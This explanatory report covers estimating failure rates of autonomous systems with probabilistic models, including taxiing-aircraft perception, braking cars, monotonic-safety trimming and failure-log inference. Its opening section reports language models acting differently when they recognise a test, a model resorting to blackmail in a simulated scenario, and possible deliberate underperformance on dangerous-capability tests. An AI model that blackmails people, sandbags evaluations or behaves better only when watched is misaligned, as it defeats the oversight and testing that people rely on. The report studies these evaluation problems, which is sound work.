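- Anthropic's researchers suppressed activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with ideas such as "fake" and "fictional", according to NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching*. The model had never resorted to blackmail in a particular simulated scenario, but now it sometimes did.

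A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six respected warnings less often in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

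What a model thinks a test is for seems to matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. The model succeeded in 61.3% of runs where it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% of runs where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which would make ignoring the warning seem right. In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen told the models that they were being tested, and this alone made no significant difference. Naming the right or wrong purpose shifted the results strongly in opposite directions. The real and test cases matched only approximately, but the experiment is good evidence that how models interpret a test can change its result.

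A simple calculation shows why more tests don't solve the problem. Suppose a model never fails when it takes a situation for a test, and fails 1% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, its failure rate is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 in tests, and 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 in real use.

It would fail 95 times as often in use as in testing. In 1,000 tests, it would have a 90% chance of no failures, and the rule for failure-free trials would then put its failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The true rate in use is more than three times that bound. The rule gives the wrong answer because almost every test situation had a feature that is rare in real use. Only about ten of the 1,000 tests would go unrecognised. Even if the testers could identify those ten, the results would show only that the failure rate was below about 26%.

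Correcting the results would require knowing how a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, and developers seldom publish this. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also considers it possible that models deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities.

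### Realistic tests, monitoring and restrictions

One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of Williams and colleagues' replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Coding agents are harder to test this way because they use tools whose results depend on files and services outside the conversation. The researchers had one language model simulate the tools' responses and asked another to tell the real runs from the simulated ones. When the simulating model had little information, the other model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had the original conversation, the matching code and records of earlier tool calls, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be easy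 for the next to identify.

Monitoring after release measures behaviour in real use. Zhao and colleagues recommend rechecking a simulator as road data accumulate, and Williams and colleagues repeat their measurements on real traffic after every release. Williams and colleagues had forecast 17 cases of calculator hacking in a million replies, but the real rate would produce about 350, so the mistake would soon be obvious. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in the same sample. Monitoring finds failures only after they have happened, which is a reason to begin with a small release, as with vehicle fleets.

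If monitoring shows that only the mix of situations has changed, engineers can reweight their old results without running new tests, as in the calculation for the district with more pedestrians. Reweighting can't supply a failure rate for a type of situation that nobody has tested, or correct a failure rate that snow or an update has changed.

In those cases, developers can restrict the system to conditions they have tested. If the car avoids streets where pedestrians might step out between parked cars, its estimated near-miss rate falls from 1.54 to about 1.15 per 1,000. Such limits work only if the system can detect when it has reached them and respond safely. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone for inspecting underground mines that retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal.

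Restricting a language model to tested conditions is harder, because the model may behave differently when it isn't being tested. Developers can still limit what an agent can do. For example, an agent without permission to delete customer records can't delete them, even if it behaves differently in use than it did in testing.

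## How much detail a model should have

Lighting, weather and traffic all change how often a system fails, so an engineer could include each of them in the model. Each addition makes the model harder to analyse and spreads the same test results over more cases. Engineers therefore have to trade a model's expressiveness (the range of behaviour it can represent) against its tractability (whether they can analyse it with the computing time and data they have). They disagree about how much detail to include. For example, Păsăreanu and colleagues left lighting out of their TaxiNet model, while Watson and colleagues included it.

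### What each type of model adds

*Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the main types of probabilistic model with an agent attempting a task. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, fails for good with probability 0.1 and times out with probability 0.1. After a timeout, the agent tries again with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives up. The table adds fault trees to the paper's list of models and a few invented details to the example, such as an average of one minute per attempt.

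| Type of model | What it adds | Result for the agent | Work for an exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Combinations of events | Fails before any retry with probability 0.15 | One pass, but up to double for each event that appears in several branches |
| Discrete-time Markov chain | Order and repetition | Eventually succeeds with probability 0.842 | One linear equation per state |
| Continuous-time Markov chain | Real time | Succeeds within two minutes with probability 0.716 | Grows with the number of states and of events before the deadline |
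| Markov decision process | Choices | Succeeds with probability 0.889 if it always retries | A linear program about the size of the model |
| Partially observable decision process | States the agent can't tell apart | Sees only that no result arrived, so failure and timeout are equally likely | Can grow exponentially with the number of steps; impossible in general without a limit |
| Stochastic game | Several agents with different aims | Succeeds with probability 0.8 if an opponent decides what happens after a timeout | Standard methods can take exponentially many rounds |

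The Markov chain gives the probability of eventual success, p, by solving the single equation p = 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 × p, so p = 0.8 / 0.95 = 0.842. A standard fault tree has no loops, so it would need a separate copy of the events for every retry. A continuous-time model takes a lot of computation when a system combines fast and slow events. If one part acts 1,000 times a second and the deadline is an hour away, the calculation has to cover about 3.6 million events.

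Adding partial observability increases computation the most, because the best next action may depend on everything the system has observed so far. With 15 possible readings per step, there are about 2 × 10³⁵ possible histories after 30 steps. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every such model, whether some strategy succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. No algorithm can always approximate the best achievable probability to within a fixed margin, either.

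These results concern finding a strategy, but engineers can still analyse a system whose strategy they already know. The taxiing aircraft's controller responds only to the latest reading, so the whole system forms an ordinary Markov chain, even though the controller never knows the aircraft's true position. Designers who need to find a strategy can limit how much the system remembers. The best strategy they find gives a success probability that the system can achieve. Solving the problem as if the system could see everything gives an upper limit, since extra information can't make the best strategy worse.

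Even the types of model that need less computation become slow if they have too many states. The number of states is the product of the number of values each variable can take, so it grows very quickly as variables are added. This problem is known as state explosion. Four lighting levels and three surface conditions would raise the taxiing aircraft's 15 states to 180, and including the previous reading would raise them to 2,700. The race car that Watson and colleagues studied has 15 sideways positions, 17 forward positions, 8 headings and up to 30 time steps, which make 61,200 combinations, although many lie off the track.

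### Detail costs data

More detail also requires more test data, because each row of an error table needs its own images. Păsăreanu and colleagues used separate tables for position and heading, with eight rows in total. A joint table has 15 rows. Adding the four lighting levels and three surface conditions would take twelve joint tables, with 180 rows in total.

The next table assumes that Boeing's 11,108 images are spread evenly over the rows. The margin is for an error that TaxiNet makes on 10.7% of images, the rate at which it reads a right heading as left. The last column applies the rule for failure-free trials to an error that never occurs among a row's images.

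| Error tables | Rows | Images per row | 95% margin, in percentage points | Upper limit on an unseen error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading only | 3 | 3,703 | 1.0 | 0.08% |
| Position and heading together | 15 | 741 | 2.2 | 0.4% |
| The same, with classes half as wide | 60 | 185 | 4.5 | 1.6% |
| Twelve joint tables | 180 | 62 | 7.7 | 4.7% |

Boeing would need about 133,000 images to keep 741 in every row of the twelve tables. Its images are also unevenly spread, and only 398 show the aircraft in the band furthest to the left. If headings are distributed there as they are overall, about 71 of those images show it pointing right. Splitting them over twelve conditions leaves about six per row. If a particular error occurs in none of the six, its rate could still be as high as about 39%.

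A simulator can supply enough data for a finer table. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) studies a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. The modelled detection probabilities depend on the distance, in 10-metre bands, and on the network's last three results, which makes 20 × 8 = 160 rows over 200 metres. The simulator produced 180,500 observations, an average of more than 1,100 per row.

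### What the TaxiNet calculations cost

The computing time depends heavily on the question. A 30-step failure probability for TaxiNet took less than 0.1 seconds, but Păsăreanu and colleagues couldn't compute confidence intervals beyond four steps within two hours. (Their count starts at one, so four steps allow three moves of the aircraft.)

To compute an interval, FACT first derives an algebraic formula for the failure probability, then searches for the highest and lowest values that the data allow. The formula for the first right turn is already

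c × l + f × (s + l),

where c and f are the probabilities that TaxiNet places the aircraft on the centre line or to the left of it, and s and l are the probabilities that it reads the heading as straight or left. Each further move multiplies and adds more terms of this kind. The model has 17 unknown probabilities, or 26 if it includes errors that never occurred in the test images. In one short calculation, including those errors raised the running time from 6 to 141 seconds and barely changed the interval.

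FACT also had trouble with very small probabilities. The probability of handing control to the pilot was around one in a million, and FACT's intervals for it didn't consistently widen as the required confidence rose. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the optimisation software couldn't handle values that small. This is a concern for anyone who wants intervals for rare failures.

Watson and colleagues measured a different saving. Computing reusable summaries of their TaxiNet scenarios took about 80 seconds, while analysing whole routes directly in PRISM took 7 seconds for two bright scenarios and 482 seconds for 64. If PRISM's time grows linearly between those two points, the summaries save time on routes of more than about 11 scenarios. PRISM's parametric method, which derives a formula as FACT does, took 7 seconds for one bright scenario and exceeded its default one-gigabyte memory limit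 with two.

### Newer methods for intervals

Păsăreanu and colleagues also considered fPMC, a newer parametric method meant to handle larger models, but found it not yet mature enough for theirs. Interval models avoid the formula. In later work, Cleaveland and colleagues represent perception as a decision process in which each probability may lie anywhere in an interval, and Peper and colleagues use the same type of model.

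To find the worst case, the analyst ranks the possible readings from most to least dangerous, gives each one its lowest permitted probability, and adds the remaining probability to the most dangerous readings first. When the aircraft points right, the 95% intervals from Boeing's images are 0.093 to 0.121 for a reading of left, 0.356 to 0.399 for straight and 0.494 to 0.538 for right. The lower ends add up to 0.943, which leaves 0.057 to distribute. The analyst adds 0.028 to left, the most dangerous reading, which brings it to its upper limit, and the other 0.029 to straight. The worst case is therefore 0.121 for left, 0.385 for straight and 0.494 for right.

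This step is easy to repeat for every state, so long runs take about as much work as they do for an ordinary decision process. But the answer is more pessimistic, because an interval model can use a different value for an unknown probability in each state, even if all the values come from the same row of an error table, while FACT's formula uses one value wherever that probability occurs.

Errors missing from the data are still hard to handle. Cleaveland and colleagues require each interval either to be exactly zero or to start above zero, so that the set of possible transitions stays fixed. Engineers therefore have to rule out an unseen error, such as TaxiNet reading a left heading as right, or assume that it sometimes happens, which is the cautious choice.

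### Simplifications that keep a bound valid

Some simplifications don't change a model's result. If TaxiNet made the same errors on both sides of the centre line, engineers could treat each state and its mirror image as one. This would reduce the aircraft's 15 states to eight and give exactly the same failure probability. But TaxiNet's errors are heavily skewed to one side, so merging the states this way would give the wrong probability.

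Other simplifications make the model more pessimistic but keep the bound valid. In their braking study, Cleaveland and colleagues divide the car's distance and speed into boxes. Two cars in the same box can be in different boxes one step later, so the model allows every box that some car could reach, and the analysis assumes the car moves to the worst one at each step. Having to consider all these possible moves makes the calculation slow.

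Cleaveland and colleagues remove many of the possible next boxes by assuming monotonic safety, which means that a car further from the obstacle is at least as safe as one closer to it, and a slower car is at least as safe as a faster one. If the next box could be either near or far at the same speed, they delete the far one. If one box is nearer but slower, the assumption doesn't rank the two, so they keep both.

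They prove that trimming leaves the lowest safety probability unchanged when the assumption holds. Any worst-case sequence that enters the safer box could instead enter the more dangerous one, where it would be at least as likely to end in a crash.

Trimming made the calculations about ten times faster for the braking example and up to about a hundred times faster for a second example, a controller that keeps water tanks from overflowing or running dry. The trimmed braking model gave a higher crash probability than a driving simulator, in which 20 of 300 runs ended in a crash.

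Trimming the model also helped a lot with a method that samples the choices at random and reports the lowest safety probability found. For a car starting 160 metres away at 18 metres per second, ten samples of the full model took 608 seconds and gave a safety probability of 0.966. One sample of the trimmed model took 12 seconds and gave 0.846. The lower figure is more cautious, because random sampling of the full model usually misses the worst choices.

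### Where monotonic safety fails

This plausible assumption isn't always true. In a counterexample from Cleaveland and colleagues, a car travels at 11 metres per second and the network detects an obstacle d metres away with probability 1 − d/20. Each detection slows the car by 10 metres per second, and the car moves once a second.

- From 13 metres, the car must detect the obstacle immediately (probability 0.35). It is then 2 metres away at 1 metre per second and must detect the obstacle again (0.90). It stops in time with probability 0.315.
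- From 14 metres, the first detection has a probability of only 0.30. The car then has two chances to make the second, which succeed with a combined probability of 0.985. It stops in time with probability 0.2955.

The extra metre makes the car slightly less safe. In another counterexample, the car brakes hard only within 11 metres of the obstacle, and it detects the obstacle half the time. Starting 20 metres away, a car travelling at 9 metres per second is 11 metres away after one second and can brake hard. At 8 metres per second, it is 12 metres away and can brake only gently. The faster car avoids a crash with probability 0.50 and the slower one with probability 0.34.

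To see how much such exceptions matter, Cleaveland and colleagues checked every possible set of choices in two small models. In the braking model, the assumption held completely for 15 of the 17 pairs of states used in trimming, and the other two pairs were probably near the points where the braking force changes. Those two exceptions invalidated the bound. The true minimum safety probability was 0.986, but the trimmed model gave 0.990, which understates the crash risk by more than a quarter. In the water tank model, trimming raised the minimum from 0.261 to 0.303.

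Cleaveland and colleagues call their results empirically conservative because the larger trimmed models still predicted more crashes than the simulator produced. This doesn't guarantee that trimmed models are conservative, since overestimates of risk elsewhere in the model may have offset the error from trimming. They leave bounding that error to future work. An error of 0.004 may be tolerable in an early comparison of designs, but it is 4,000 times a permitted risk of one in a million. A safer approach would be to keep all the choices near braking and detection thresholds and trim only elsewhere, after checking that the assumption behind trimming holds there.

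### Failure records without enough detail

Missing detail in an operating record can also mislead. A log may show that a car's safety monitor failed without showing whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad show that counting both simply as failures can lead to a far too optimistic claim, even with conservative Bayesian inference.

In their example, an assessor is 90% sure that the monitor's total failure rate is at most t = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, and believes that neither type of failure has a rate below 10⁻¹⁵. After 9 × 10¹¹ decisions without a failure, the assessor can be 95% sure that the total rate is at most b, about 0.8% higher than t. The monitor then fails once, and the question is how many further successes would restore 95% confidence.

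In the worst case, a good monitor fails at rate t and a bad one just above b, and the odds before the failure are 19 to 1 that the monitor is good. Let s be the rate at which the good monitor produces the kind of failure that the log shows. The failure multiplies the odds by s/b, and each later success multiplies them by about 1 + (b − t). The number of successes needed is therefore about

ln(b/s) / (b − t).

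| What the assessor knows | s | Confidence after the failure | Further successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a failure occurred | t | 94.96% | 9.1 billion |
| The type, with a minimum rate for each type | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.017% | 14 trillion |
| The type, with no minimum rate for each type | 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

These results match Salako and Muhammad's finding that recording the type of failure raises the number of decisions required to about 10¹³, three orders of magnitude more than without it. With 1,000 cars each making ten decisions a second around the clock, restoring the assessor's confidence would take 11 days if the type of failure were not recorded and 44 years if it were.

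The difference arises because a good monitor might make almost all its errors as false alarms, in which case a missed danger would be very strong evidence that the monitor is bad. A log that doesn't record the type of error leaves out this possibility, so even the most pessimistic belief about the total error rate doesn't account for it.

The larger figure depends on the assessor having said so little about each type. If the assessor could show that missed dangers make up at least a tenth of a good monitor's failures, s would be t/10 after a missed danger, and the requirement would fall to about 2.8 trillion successes, which is still about 300 times the figure without the type.

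When the types of failure are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest result. Two failures could be two missed dangers, two false alarms, or one of each. If there have been no failures, the missing detail makes no difference.

Recording the type can be difficult. If the monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so engineers have to reconstruct it in simulation from the data recorded before the car braked. Developers should therefore save those data even if their current model doesn't use them, because they can merge detailed records later but may be unable to recover details they never saved.

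### Deciding whether to add a variable

Engineers can use the following procedure to decide whether a variable, such as the light on a taxiway, belongs in the model.

1. State the question and the highest acceptable failure probability. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a server, where the length of the request queue matters for response time but the storage space doesn't.
2. Ask whether the variable persists between steps or affects several components at once. If it changes independently at every step and the model already treats all the components together, an average error table gives the same answer.
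3. Run the model with the variable fixed at its best value and then at its worst. If both results are acceptable, leave the variable out. With a limit of 0.05, the aircraft passes in bright light (0.030) and fails in the dark (0.551), so lighting has to stay in the model.
4. Count the test results available for each new row. With 741 images in a row, splitting them equally between wet and dry surfaces gives a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points for the difference between two error rates near 11%. A difference of two points would be lost in the noise, whereas TaxiNet's heading accuracy differs by 37 points between bright and dark images. If there is too little data for a split, collect more or use an interval wide enough to cover both conditions.
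5. Time the larger model on a short run before committing to it. If it is too slow, try reusable summaries or a simplification that keeps the bound valid.
6. Compare the old and new results. If the change is smaller than the uncertainty and doesn't affect the decision, return to the simpler model but keep recording the variable, because its effect may grow after an update or a move to a new site.
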